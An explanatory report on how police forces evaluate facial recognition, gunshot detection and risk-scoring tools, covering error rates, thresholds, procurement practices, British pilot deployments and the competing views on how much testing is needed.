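# How police agencies test and accept AI tools before deploying them

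## The tools and the three kinds of test

Police forces use software to identify people from images of their faces, to detect gunfire, and to estimate who is likely to be involved in crime and where it is likely to happen. Most of these products come from private companies, and a force that buys one has to decide whether it works well enough to use. An acceptance test checks whether a tool meets the buyer's standard before it goes into use. The test's scope depends on the tool's inputs and outputs and on who acts on the results.

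### What goes in and what comes out

A face search usually begins after a crime, when an officer has a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera or a witness's phone. The software finds the face in this picture, called the probe image, and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It compares the template with those of a gallery, a collection of known faces such as custody photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then ranks the faces by score and returns the top ones as a candidate list, which a person looks through for a likely match.

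British police call this retrospective facial recognition. Their national gallery, the Police National Database, holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports over 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator compares the returned faces with the probe by eye, then passes any match to an investigating officer, who considers it alongside the other evidence.

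The candidate list depends on two settings, the number of faces it may contain and the threshold, which is the similarity score below which the software reports nothing. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a search that always returns eight faces with one that returns only faces above a threshold. If the person is not in the gallery, the first search still returns eight faces, all of them wrong. Grother therefore gives the algorithm a false alarm rate of 100% in that mode, and only the reviewer can reject the wrong faces. A threshold allows the software to return an empty list, but the user may be able to lower it. In Grother's sketch of the process for the vendor Clearview AI, a search that returns no faces at a threshold of 45 produces two leads once the user lowers it to 42.

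Live facial recognition makes the same comparison in real time. Cameras film people in a public place, and the software checks each face against a watchlist, a gallery of wanted people that the force draws up for the operation. It returns at most one match per face, and only if the match scores above the threshold. A nearby officer receives the alert and decides whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the system automatically deletes the face data. POST reports that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition by March 2026. The technology scanned 4.6 million faces there during 2024.

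Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones on rooftops and other high points, typically 15 to 20 per square mile, according to *Police Technology*, an overview from Illinois's criminal justice research agency (ICJIA). A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and the system uses those differences to locate the source. Sound travels about 1,125 feet per second, according to *Gunshot Detection* (Mares, 2022), a guide for police. If one microphone picks up the bang half a second before another, the source is roughly 560 feet closer to the first. The points on the map that fit this difference form a curve. A third microphone gives another curve, and the bang came from a point where the curves cross. More microphones help identify the right crossing.

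Next, software called a classifier labels the bang as gunfire, fireworks, a backfiring exhaust or something else. Some systems then alert the police within seconds, while others first have a person listen to the recording. ShotSpotter, the best-known product, sends a clip to the company's review center that starts two seconds before the bang and ends four seconds after it. An analyst there confirms or rejects it as gunfire and may add that the weapon was automatic or that several people fired. The alert then appears on a dispatcher's screen or an officer's phone. The whole process takes under 60 seconds, according to *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the manufacturer, SoundThinking.

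The force buys the listener's judgment along with the tool, and can influence it. New York's police asked the company to label sounds as either gunfire or non-gunfire, and not as "probable gunfire", according to an internal company document quoted in the Examiner's *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*. An officer who receives an alert labeled this way can't see the listener's doubt. Forces can also depend on the supplier to understand the product. A description of ShotSpotter published by the City and County of San Francisco (2021) shares whole sentences with the manufacturer's own.

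Risk-scoring tools use records instead of pictures or sounds. A tool for places typically divides a city into small cells and uses the dates and locations of past crime reports to rank the cells by how likely a crime is in each during the coming shift or week. A tool for people uses information such as previous arrests, convictions, age and past victimization to rate the chance that someone will offend or come to harm, as a number or a band (low, medium or high). Commanders or officers then decide where to patrol and whom to visit. Both tools predict future events, so nobody can check a score when it is produced. When the event does happen, the police usually learn of it through the same kinds of reports and arrests that the tool uses, which leave out unrecorded crime.

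### One face search, tested three ways

The vocabulary of testing comes from biometrics, the automated recognition of people by bodily traits. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021) distinguishes technology, scenario and operational evaluations. The search facility of the Police National Database is a convenient example because there is a detailed technology test of it.

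A technology test runs the algorithm alone on a fixed set of data. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports such a test of the database's search software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies but including some police cadets, and placed one picture of each among about 180,000 custody images. It then ran 3,513 searches for people in that set. With no threshold on the match score, the software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of them.

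That is strong evidence that the algorithm can tell people apart in decent photographs. Because the data stay fixed, a laboratory can also compare rival products or later versions on the same pictures. NIST's long-running public benchmarks are tests of this type. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, unlike a ceiling camera's image of a hooded figure. The gallery was also about one-ninetieth the size of the real one. The searches ran in batches with no operator, so the test could not measure how often a trained reviewer picks the wrong face from a list or overlooks the right one.

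A scenario test would simulate the whole process. Volunteers might walk through a mock shop under an ordinary security camera, after which trained operators would pull stills from the footage, search a gallery and decide whom, if anyone, to name. Because the testers know who every volunteer is, they can score the final decision as well as the software's list. They can also vary the camera angle, the lighting or the length of the list, one at a time. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for legislators by a policing reform group at New York University's law school, cites a 2020 scenario test for the US Department of Homeland Security. The test, which covered the identification of masked travelers, found higher average error rates for people with darker skin, which gave vendors a reason to fix their products. Such tests are expensive, and the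 group suggests that one state or federal agency run them for everyone. Scenario tests can't reproduce ordinary working conditions, with a real backlog of cases, tired staff and whatever pictures come in.

An operational test measures the system as the force uses it, with its own probe images, gallery, settings and staff. The Policing Project considers this the best way to learn how well a particular agency's system performs, which seems right. It is also the hardest test to score, because in a real case nobody knows for certain who is in the probe image. If the search produces no match, the person may be missing from the gallery, the software may have failed to find them, or the operator may have passed over the right face, and the record looks the same in all three cases. Testers can get round this by slipping pictures of known volunteers into the normal workload.

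The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage from five real police deployments, in which volunteers walked past the cameras among the public. The laboratory ran the software on the recordings afterwards, so it correctly classed the work as a technology evaluation. But the stated objective was to assess performance "in an operational setting", so a police buyer in a hurry could easily mistake it for an operational test.

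The biometric standard does not cover gunshot detectors or risk scores, but the same three kinds of test can be applied to them. Playing stored recordings to a gunshot classifier is a technology test. Firing live rounds from known spots within range of the microphones is closer to a scenario test. The usual laboratory test of crime forecasting software is to withhold last year's records and check whether the software can predict them. This does not show what happens once officers start to act on the forecast.

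### Error rates, thresholds and gallery size

Two rates describe the errors of a face search. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who *are* in the gallery that fail to return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the gallery that return at least one candidate.

An invented example shows how the threshold affects both kinds of error. A police force runs ten searches. Five are for people in the gallery, whose own photographs score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82 and 0.74. The other five are for people who are not in the gallery, and the most similar stranger in each search scores 0.86, 0.79, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.58. At a threshold of 0.70, the software finds all five people in the gallery but also returns a stranger in three of the other searches. At 0.80, it misses one person and returns one stranger. At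 0.90, it misses three people and returns no strangers. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the two groups' scores overlap.

The National Physical Laboratory measured the same trade-off in the Cognitec software, using a further 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery:

| Threshold | False negative identification rate | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
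| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more people in every thousand searches for someone who is in the database, but it also raises the false positive rate twelvefold. Which setting is better depends on what the force does with a candidate, so the choice is more about policing than software. The scale is specific to this algorithm, and 0.80 means something different on another product. The 0.0% in the top row reflects no false positives in 3,914 searches, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,300, even if every search were independent.

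Gallery size matters because every extra face is another chance for a stranger to look similar. Call the chance that one comparison of two different people clears the threshold *f*, and the number of faces in the gallery *N*. A search for an absent person comes back clean only if all *N* comparisons stay below the threshold, which gives the formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*:

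false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* while that product is small.

Grother applies it to a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats. With *f* at one in a million, a visitor who is not on the list has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false matches. At the same *f*, nearly one search in ten produces a false match with a gallery of 100,000 faces, and 63% do with a million. The usual remedy is a higher threshold, which causes more misses.

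NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms don't follow the formula, and that some of them hold the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Corsight software with 180,000 faces and scaled the result down in proportion, which gave a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. If the software is one of the exceptions, those figures would understate its false alert rate.

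The false positive rate is also easily confused with the share of alerts that are wrong. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live recognition alerts in 2024–25, and POST counts 2,067 of them as true, so about one alert in 200 was false. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, or roughly one in 330,000, calculated by dividing the same ten errors by the number of faces scanned. Both figures are correct, but the share of false alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people walk by (in a crowd with none, every alert is false). Neither figure measures how many wanted people passed the cameras unnoticed.

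### Accuracy, benefit and fairness

A tool can be accurate and still do little for policing. The ISO/IEC performance standard does not cover cost or benefit, so a product can pass even a flawless technical test without any evidence that it helps police solve more crimes. In December 2025 the Home Office said its national evaluation of how facial recognition affects crime was still under way. The same factsheet listed thirteen forces as past or present users of live facial recognition. Arrest totals are not enough to show a benefit. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after facial recognition alerts, but officers might have found some of those people anyway, and the staff on each operation could have been doing other work.

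Gunshot detection shows the difference most clearly. Drawing on studies and company figures from before 2020, ICJIA concluded that the technology seemed to detect at least 80% of shots, though what counts as accuracy is disputed. It also found too little evidence to say the technology reduced gun crime. Reporters in San Francisco had found one arrest for a gun-related offense among more than 3,000 alerts over two and a half years. The company replied that the product is meant to tell police about gunfire nobody reports, and that arrests are the wrong measure. That is a fair point, but a buyer who accepts it would need to measure something else, such as whether ambulances reach the wounded sooner.

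A buyer also needs to know who bears the errors, which an average can hide. Grother works through an example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. False matches occur only within a group, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 comparisons in the smaller group and 1 in 10 million in the larger. In 1,000 searches per group for people who are not in the gallery, the smaller group gets about 200 false positives and the larger one 8. The overall rate is about 10%, but the rate is about 20% for the smaller group and 0.8% for the larger. If the force searches for members of the smaller group three times as often, that group's false positives rise from 200 to 600 with no change to the software. A laboratory can measure the false match rates, but only the force knows who is in its gallery and whom its officers search for.

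## How agencies buy and accept AI tools in practice

A police force can try an AI tool on its own old cases after a demonstration, record how well it performs during a free trial, write a performance standard into the contract, run a pilot, or check the results before renewing. Many agencies skip most of these steps. Pilots get the most effort, but in the best-documented examples, all of them British, the police rarely said beforehand what result would count as a failure.

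### Demonstrations and free trials

A purchase often starts at a trade show. Most exhibitors at the annual conference of the International Association of Chiefs of Police now offer software, analytics or sensors, according to *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars*, an April 2026 guide for police buyers by Matthew Barter and Ian Adams in Police Chief Magazine. Barter and Adams find the products impressive in demonstrations but warn that many of the vendors' claims lack evidence that would survive even minimal scrutiny.

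The vendor chooses the examples in a demonstration, so the simplest remedy is for the force to bring its own. A force considering a face search product could supply probe images from a hundred closed cases in which it knows who the person was, plus images of some people who are not in the gallery. This test would give the force rough error rates on its own pictures at little cost.

More often, agencies ask questions before they buy. Police1's *IACP 2025 Quick Take* reports that the Texas Department of Public Safety keeps an inventory of more than 50 AI-enabled tools and, before buying another, asks whether anyone has tested it for bias and what its known limitations are. The answers usually come from the vendor, and the buyer needs someone who can judge them. *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026), a brief from the National Policing Institute, an American research organization,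 describes an agency that examined the data behind a vendor's success claims and found a fundamental flaw in the method. A participant in the discussion reported in the brief warned that buyers will be fooled if they don't know how the vendor defines success.

Free trials let officers use a tool before their force has made any decision about it. Clearview AI, which searches a gallery of billions of photographs copied from websites and social media, built its early business this way. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that the company offered 30-day trials to individual officers, who then urged their departments to buy. BuzzFeed News later obtained data listing 1,803 publicly funded bodies whose employees had used or tried the service by February 2020, often without their superiors' knowledge. A department that doesn't know about a trial can't set a threshold, require a second reviewer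 or record how many of the leads were wrong.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the same lack of control at the federal level. In June 2021 it reported on 14 agencies that used face search systems belonging to other bodies, such as states or private companies. Thirteen did not track which systems their employees used. One agency told the auditors that its staff used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. A second audit, in September 2023, covered seven agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. All seven had started using face search services without requiring training in facial recognition, and their staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required. These are large federal agencies with legal and privacy offices, so small local departments are unlikely to have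 kept better records.

Even an authorized trial tends to produce opinions instead of measurements. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) describes two studies that randomly assigned officers to use AI report-writing software. Both found no time savings, although officers and supervisors believed the software saved time. A department that had only asked its trial users would have bought the software to save time that it did not save.

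### Routes to a contract

In a formal tender, the agency publishes its requirements and suppliers compete to meet them, so the agency can test every bidder's product on the same data. But *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study of seven US local governments, found that they acquired most of their AI tools in other ways. Employees pay with a purchasing card, sign up for a free subscription, accept a donation, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. The study was not specific to police, but police departments can acquire tools in all of these ways. Most proposals for reforming AI procurement concern only the formal tender.

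A piggyback or cooperative contract may follow a careful evaluation, but that evaluation reflects another buyer's needs and data. In a sole-source purchase, the agency declares that only one supplier can meet its need, so it has no rival product to compare. A grant weakens the incentive to test because the agency pays little at first and has less reason to ask whether the tool is worth its price. When the grant ends, the agency has to pay the subscription fee from its own budget. Barter and Adams warn against covering recurring costs with one-time money. A grant-maker could offset the weaker incentive by paying for an evaluation along with the tool.

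Some AI tools reach officers without being purchased. Don Zoufal, a legal adviser who spoke at the 2025 police chiefs' conference, told agencies to cover AI in every new technology contract, because products without it now may gain it later. A force that tested the original version would then be using a feature it had never examined. Agencies also build their own tools. A deputy at the San Diego County Sheriff's Office wrote an interview transcription system over two weekends, and it is now in active use. Building a tool in-house avoids exaggerated vendor claims, but it also means there is no contract that might have required a test.

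Where there is a contract, the performance terms vary widely. SoundThinking's agreements with American cities commonly guarantee that ShotSpotter will detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered area. A city can check this only if it learns of the shots the system missed. A contract can also give a police department a reason to keep poor results quiet. When Alhambra, California, bought the crime forecasting software PredPol in 2012, the contract required the city to supply testimonials and introduce the company to other agencies, SF Weekly reported in 2013.

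For a percentage in a contract to work as an acceptance test, the parties also need to agree on what data to measure it with, who measures it, and what happens if the product falls short (the buyer might withhold payment, for instance). The San Diego office writes performance milestones and rights to its own data into every vendor contract, according to the National Policing Institute. That office has a technology team of about 80 people. Smaller buyers have less leverage, and *Legacy Procurement Practices* describes many vendors as uncooperative when government employees try to understand and reduce the harms of an AI product.

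### How many agencies test

The available surveys give only a rough idea of how common testing is. The National Policing Institute polled 217 law enforcement attendees at a conference of the Commission on Accreditation for Law Enforcement Agencies. Of these, 38% said they were using AI, 32% that they were pilot-testing or evaluating it, and 20% that they were not using it.

The poll is weak evidence about American policing as a whole. The country has nearly 18,000 state and local agencies, 93% of them with fewer than 100 sworn officers. People at an accreditation conference probably come from agencies more interested than most in written standards. Several respondents may have come from the same agency, and each could decide what counted as AI. The 32% also can't be read as a testing rate, because "evaluating" could mean anything from a controlled comparison to watching a few demonstrations,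 and nobody asked the 38% whether they had tested their tools before adopting them.

Microsoft hosted and funded the institute's April 2026 roundtable, which leaders from 13 mostly West Coast agencies attended by invitation. The institute reports that 83% of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool, 61% had a person or committee responsible for governing AI, and 44% had given no staff any AI training. The institute probably counted people instead of agencies, because all three percentages fit a group of 18, while 83% and 44% are impossible with 13. Either way, the sample is tiny and leans toward departments already interested in AI. The typical department is unlikely to be doing better on training, since nearly half of this group reported none.

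Microsoft also told the roundtable that 57% of public sector agencies worldwide have several AI proof-of-concept projects under way, but only 12% have moved such projects into production. The institute blames poor governance for the gap. Part of the gap may be a good sign, because trials are meant to let agencies test products and reject some of them.

### The Metropolitan Police trials of 2016 to 2019

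A pilot is a force's first chance to see a tool working with its own staff and data, but it can inform a decision only if the force knows what it is looking for. Legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who reviewed European police trials of live facial recognition, argue in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* that testers should state a trial's purpose and threshold for success in advance. They should specify whether the trial will test accuracy, practical benefit or both. Barter and Adams add a comparison group that carries on as usual and is as similar as possible to the group with the tool.

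London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments of live facial recognition between August 2016 and February 2019, at locations including the Notting Hill Carnival, a shopping center in east London and the streets of Soho. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six from the control rooms and on the street. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) traces what happened to each alert. Of 46 alerts, 42 were usable for the analysis. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible and set out to stop the person in the other 26 cases. Four of those people were lost in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the software had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

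In the press article *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, Thompson (2019) divided the eight correct matches by all 42 alerts, which counts the 20 people whom nobody identified as errors. Fussey and Murray explicitly warn against that reading. The software was right in between 19% and 67% of alerts, depending on how many of those 20 matches were correct. The firmer finding is that 14 of the 22 people whom officers stopped and checked were not the person on the watchlist. Even this figure combines results from different conditions, because the police installed better cameras partway through the six deployments and enlarged the watchlist from 306 names to more than 2,000.

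In its evaluation document, the Met planned to assess what performance to expect from the technology in live use, what influences that performance and which functions were missing. Fussey and Murray found no comparable plan for the other stated purpose, finding out whether live recognition is a useful police tactic. The force had not defined success, and it was unclear how the deployments could show the system's effect on communities or how to fit it into ordinary policing. The Met also had no comparison, such as a similar operation in which officers looked for the same wanted people without the cameras.

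Paul Wiles, then the government's Biometrics Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that police tend to see a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". Wiles himself saw a trial as a way to decide from the evidence whether to go ahead. A trial in the police sense can hardly fail, because the force has already assumed that it will use the tool.

The Met could have tested the tool's accuracy separately from its usefulness to police. London's Policing Ethics Panel noted that a simulation with consenting volunteers would have given basic error rates without involving the public. Police in Berlin used volunteers for their watchlist, and US government testers had run software in live conditions with no police response. When the Met held a volunteers-only test in April 2019, after the ten deployments, its evaluators told Fussey and Murray that it offered only limited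 lessons for policing. That is a fair objection to relying on volunteers alone. But the main reason to accept the intrusion of a live operation is to learn whether the tool helps the police, and the Met had not planned to measure that.

Yeung and Li also criticise trials of this type because they could not count the wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. This slightly overstates the problem, since Fussey and Murray mention that each deployment included a few volunteers for the technical evaluation, but it is true of the real people on the watchlist. The Computer Weekly article also quotes the Met's admission that its early operational testing "was limited", which the force gave as its reason for commissioning the National Physical Laboratory to test the system. The forces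 involved published that work in April 2023, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). By then the Met had been using live facial recognition in ordinary operations since 2020.

### Croydon, the railway and Holyhead

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition using cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of Croydon's high street, instead of its usual vans. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, including people wanted for kidnap and rape. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and there was one false alert. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and offenses against women and girls fell by 21%.

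The arrests are good evidence that the system finds wanted people. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so ordinary policing was evidently unlikely to find her soon. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras reduce crime. The Met compared Croydon only with its own past and reported no figures for a similar town center without cameras, so the fall may reflect a wider trend. It chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime tends to fall in places chosen when it is high, whatever the police do. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 101 hours of operation, or roughly 2% of the six months, and extra officers were on the street for all of those hours. The pilot may still have had a lasting effect, since the arrests removed some offenders and others may have stayed away, but it could not separate the effect of the cameras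 from that of the officers.

Facial recognition had been used on the high street before, and the Met gives the success of earlier deployments in Croydon as one reason for choosing it. The new element was how the cameras were mounted, so the useful comparison would have been with van-mounted cameras on arrests per officer-hour, cost per operation and set-up time. The announcement includes none of these figures and no pass mark. The Met said it would keep using the cameras.

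British Transport Police, the national force for the railways, began its own trial of live facial recognition in London stations in 2026. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of about £320,000 and produced one false match and no arrests. In June, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch had reported one false alert and no correct ones after 330,000 faces, in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). In August the force extended the trial to November and moved it into Underground stations, starting at Victoria. British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* describes the aim as assessing how the technology performs in a railway setting, which any result would satisfy.

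The Croydon and railway deployments scanned similar numbers of faces and produced one false alert each, but Croydon led to 173 arrests and the railway to none. The most likely explanation is that fewer people on the watchlist walked past the railway cameras. The Met drew up each Croydon watchlist within 24 hours of the operation, using local intelligence, and 61% of the offenses behind the arrests had taken place in Croydon. A mainline station draws people from all over the country, and few of them may be on any given watchlist. But the software may also have missed people in the rush, and the published figures can't rule that out. The force could find out in a day or two by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk through at busy times. If the system recognized them, the problem would be the choice of place or watchlist, and scanning more faces would not fix it. An extension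 without this test may produce the same result on another platform.

In November 2025 the Home Office began testing live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at the ferry port of Holyhead in Wales, with a target false alert rate of 0.1%. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports eight deployments, about 7,500 faces, two interventions, one arrest or other disposal, and no incorrect alerts. The first entry in the government's data, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, covers three days and ten sailings, during which the system detected 2,038 faces and produced no alerts.

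The system raised no false alerts in 7,500 faces, so the true rate is very probably below 0.04%, and the sample was large enough to show that the system met its 0.1% target. But the target was easy. As a share of faces seen, 0.1% would have allowed seven false alerts at Holyhead, and it is more than 300 times the rate the Met was already reporting from London. The target also covered only false alerts, so a system that never raised an alert would have met it. A more demanding target would also have required the system to find a minimum share of planted volunteers.

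### Sign-off and renewal

Senior officers approve the tool for use after a pilot, or sometimes before it. In England and Wales, the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, requires a force to have a policy before it deploys live facial recognition. British Transport Police (2026) list the documents that support theirs, including an equality impact assessment, a data protection impact assessment, a legal mandate and the results of deployments. Only the deployment results contain evidence about how the system performs, and a force gets them only after it has started using the system. The paperwork can also come late. The earliest legal mandate that Fussey and Murray obtained from the Met dates from July 2018, after five of the ten deployments.

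Renewal is the final opportunity to review a tool. Forces used to buy software outright and keep it for years, but since the mid-2010s many vendors have moved to subscriptions. Barter and Adams describe multi-year contracts that raise the price on a schedule and renew automatically unless the customer gives notice. The notice period often falls at the wrong point in the annual budget cycle, so a contract can continue with little discussion.

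Contract renewal is in principle the best time to test a tool, because the force has a year or more of its own records. Barter and Adams suggest checking how often staff use the tool, how often it changed a decision or a result, whether courts have accepted its output, whether officers follow the policy, and what complaints it has caused. They also suggest setting an alert several months before each renewal date so that commanders have time to review the figures. These checks work only if someone decided at the start what to record. A force that didn't count false leads in the first year can't recover that number in the third, and if the contract renews automatically, the force keeps paying the vendor even without that evidence.

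## Three views on how much testing is enough

Police forces, researchers and civil liberties groups disagree about how much testing a tool needs before officers use it. In Milwaukee, the police tried out face recognition and asked to adopt it, saying it solves crimes faster and that a match would never be the sole basis for an arrest. Eleven of the 15 Common Council members signed a letter opposing the plan because of bias and potential overreach, according to Biometric Update's *Police use of facial recognition continues to raise public concerns*. The article also mentions people who would base the decision on tests.

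Many British groups stated their positions in response to a Home Office paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which was open for comments until February 2026. The debate in both countries is mostly about facial recognition, but the arguments also apply to gunshot detectors and risk scores.

### Benchmarks and human review are enough

The argument for buying a tool based on a good benchmark score starts from the premise that police treat its output only as a lead. "A facial recognition match is merely a lead; it is not probable cause," New York's police commissioner, Dermot Shea, said in 2020, as quoted in Biometric Update's *NYPD’s new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban*. (Probable cause is the standard of evidence US law requires for an arrest.) The Home Office's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition*,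 calls a match "only ever one piece of intelligence". *Guiding Principles for Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), limits search results to generating leads and calls for trained users.

Don Erickson and Dan Merkle give the fullest version of the argument in *Facial recognition is solving crimes*. Erickson runs the Security Industry Association, a trade body for security technology companies. Merkle chairs its AI advisory board and advises a face recognition vendor. They compare a possible match to an anonymous tip, which investigators must back up with independent evidence before they arrest anyone. By the same logic, a police department doesn't need to know what share of anonymous tips are true before it opens a tip line, because detectives check each tip.

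If police treat a tool's outputs as leads, they can expect some to be wrong. The Security Industry Association (2019) argued in an early statement that false positives are inevitable because similarity scores are based on probability. It held that a system that often returns wrong candidates is not necessarily flawed, but that the user needs a threshold suited to the task and a person to confirm any match with serious consequences.

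The software still has to be accurate, and Erickson and Merkle think independent tests already show that it can be. They cite NIST's evaluations, in which many leading algorithms are well over 99% accurate and perform consistently across demographic groups, and add that software and human verification together are more accurate than either alone. They count seven reported cases in six years in which face recognition allegedly led to a wrongful arrest, and blame each on a breakdown in how people established probable cause. They therefore recommend mostly procedural remedies, such as a public policy, training, and a second reviewer with no connection to the investigation. They also tell agencies to buy algorithms that NIST or another independent body has tested, but don't ask them to measure accuracy on their own images.

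British police can also point to their record. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the Police National Database, according to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics* (2025), Neil Basu, a former head of counterterrorism policing, supports the government's plans and says every use has a "police officer safety net", meaning an officer checks that the identification is correct.

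The other half of the argument concerns what a force loses by waiting. The Home Office describes a case in which a man followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police searched with images from security cameras, including those on the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. Live facial recognition also helped the force find a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of sexual exploitation. A force that spends a year on tests may go without such results in that time. Lindsey Chiswick, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, says the live version produces more arrests than would otherwise be possible.

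Police leaders apply the argument to AI in general. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) expects AI to save forces six million hours a year, about as much time as 3,000 officers work, according to the New Statesman (2026). Alex Murray, its AI lead, warns in the NPCC's *Policing will always use artificial intelligence responsibly* that technology is moving fast and "will never be this slow again", so forces need to mobilize now. This speed is also a practical objection to long trials, because a vendor may have replaced the product before the results arrive.

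People who hold this view do accept rules. Police Chief Magazine's *Commonsense Facial Recognition Technology Policy* urges officers to help the public distinguish sensible guardrails from proposals that could disrupt effective use. Requiring a long test before every purchase could be one of those disruptive proposals.

### Independent tests in local conditions should come first

The Policing Project accepts NIST's benchmarks as a minimum standard and would let police buy face recognition only from vendors whose algorithms score well on them across demographic groups. But it compares these benchmarks to testing a race car's engine, which shows little about how the car and driver will perform in a race. It therefore wants every agency that uses the technology to run an operational test or submit its system to independent experts.

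The Policing Project calls the claim that NIST's tests and a human reviewer are adequate "appealing but wrong". Reviewers may trust the computer's output too much (automation bias). People are also generally poor at identifying unfamiliar faces, which is the reviewer's job, and they recognize faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races. The group says nobody should assume that review improves results without measuring it, though it does not say that review always makes them worse.

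The Policing Project extends the argument to other tools in *Six Steps Policymakers Can Take Now for Safer and More Effective AI*. It argues that public agencies' AI systems remain largely untested in real-world conditions and that vendors have an incentive to promote their best figures. It wants agencies to require third-party evaluations, then run a limited, monitored pilot before any large-scale use. It also wants them to record what the tool achieves, which would be useful even without a measure of its technical accuracy.

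A national task force with members from policing, the AI industry and civil rights groups reached a similar position. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) calls for validation by experts with no ties to the vendor or the agency, particularly where errors could lead to wrongful detention. The task force also asks whether a system demonstrably outperforms alternatives such as better training or more resources.

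Few police departments could do all this alone. *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, proposes a central body that would set mandatory technical standards and help the 43 forces of England and Wales test against them. JUSTICE argues that without such a body, AI companies' commercial interests will determine the standards. In the United States, the Policing Project suggests statewide purchasing rules, because most agencies are too small to influence vendors on their own.

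Sharing the work would also weaken the objection about delay, because one careful evaluation could serve many forces, leaving each with a shorter check of its own images, settings and staff. Early scrutiny can also save money. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best time to identify a tool likely to worsen racial disparities is when a force first has the idea, before sunk costs make it hard to change course.

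### Some tools should not be bought, or not yet

Civil liberties groups would still object to some tools even if those tools were more accurate. The British organization Liberty bases its case on human rights law, which allows the state to interfere with privacy only when this is necessary in a democratic society. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) argues that "necessity is not the same thing as utility." Even if a trial shows that live facial recognition finds wanted people, it can't show that finding them justifies scanning the faces of everyone else on the street.

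The argument is clearest for protests, where Liberty would never allow facial recognition. Attending a protest reveals a person's political views, often to the authorities it is aimed at, and people may have good reason to stay anonymous. Liberty cites a 2019 finding by London's Policing Ethics Panel that 38% of people aged 16 to 24 would stay away from events where they knew police were using live facial recognition. More accurate software would not solve this problem, because it would identify more of the protesters.

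Except at protests, where its position differs, Liberty would ban live facial recognition by default and allow exceptions for the most serious crimes, imminent threats to life, and searches for particular missing people or victims of abduction and trafficking. An independent authority would have to approve each use. For searches made after a crime, Liberty accepts a lower threshold and suggests using the list of offenses that already governs how long police may keep DNA profiles and fingerprints.

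Liberty has a different objection to software that claims to read emotions. It says the science does not support inferring complex feelings from physical traits, particularly across diverse populations. If so, no amount of field testing would make the product fit to buy. Liberty supports banning such tools in principle, but suggests as an alternative a regulator that would refuse any tool claiming to read "emotions, truth or faces" unless it met requirements for scientific validity and respect for rights.

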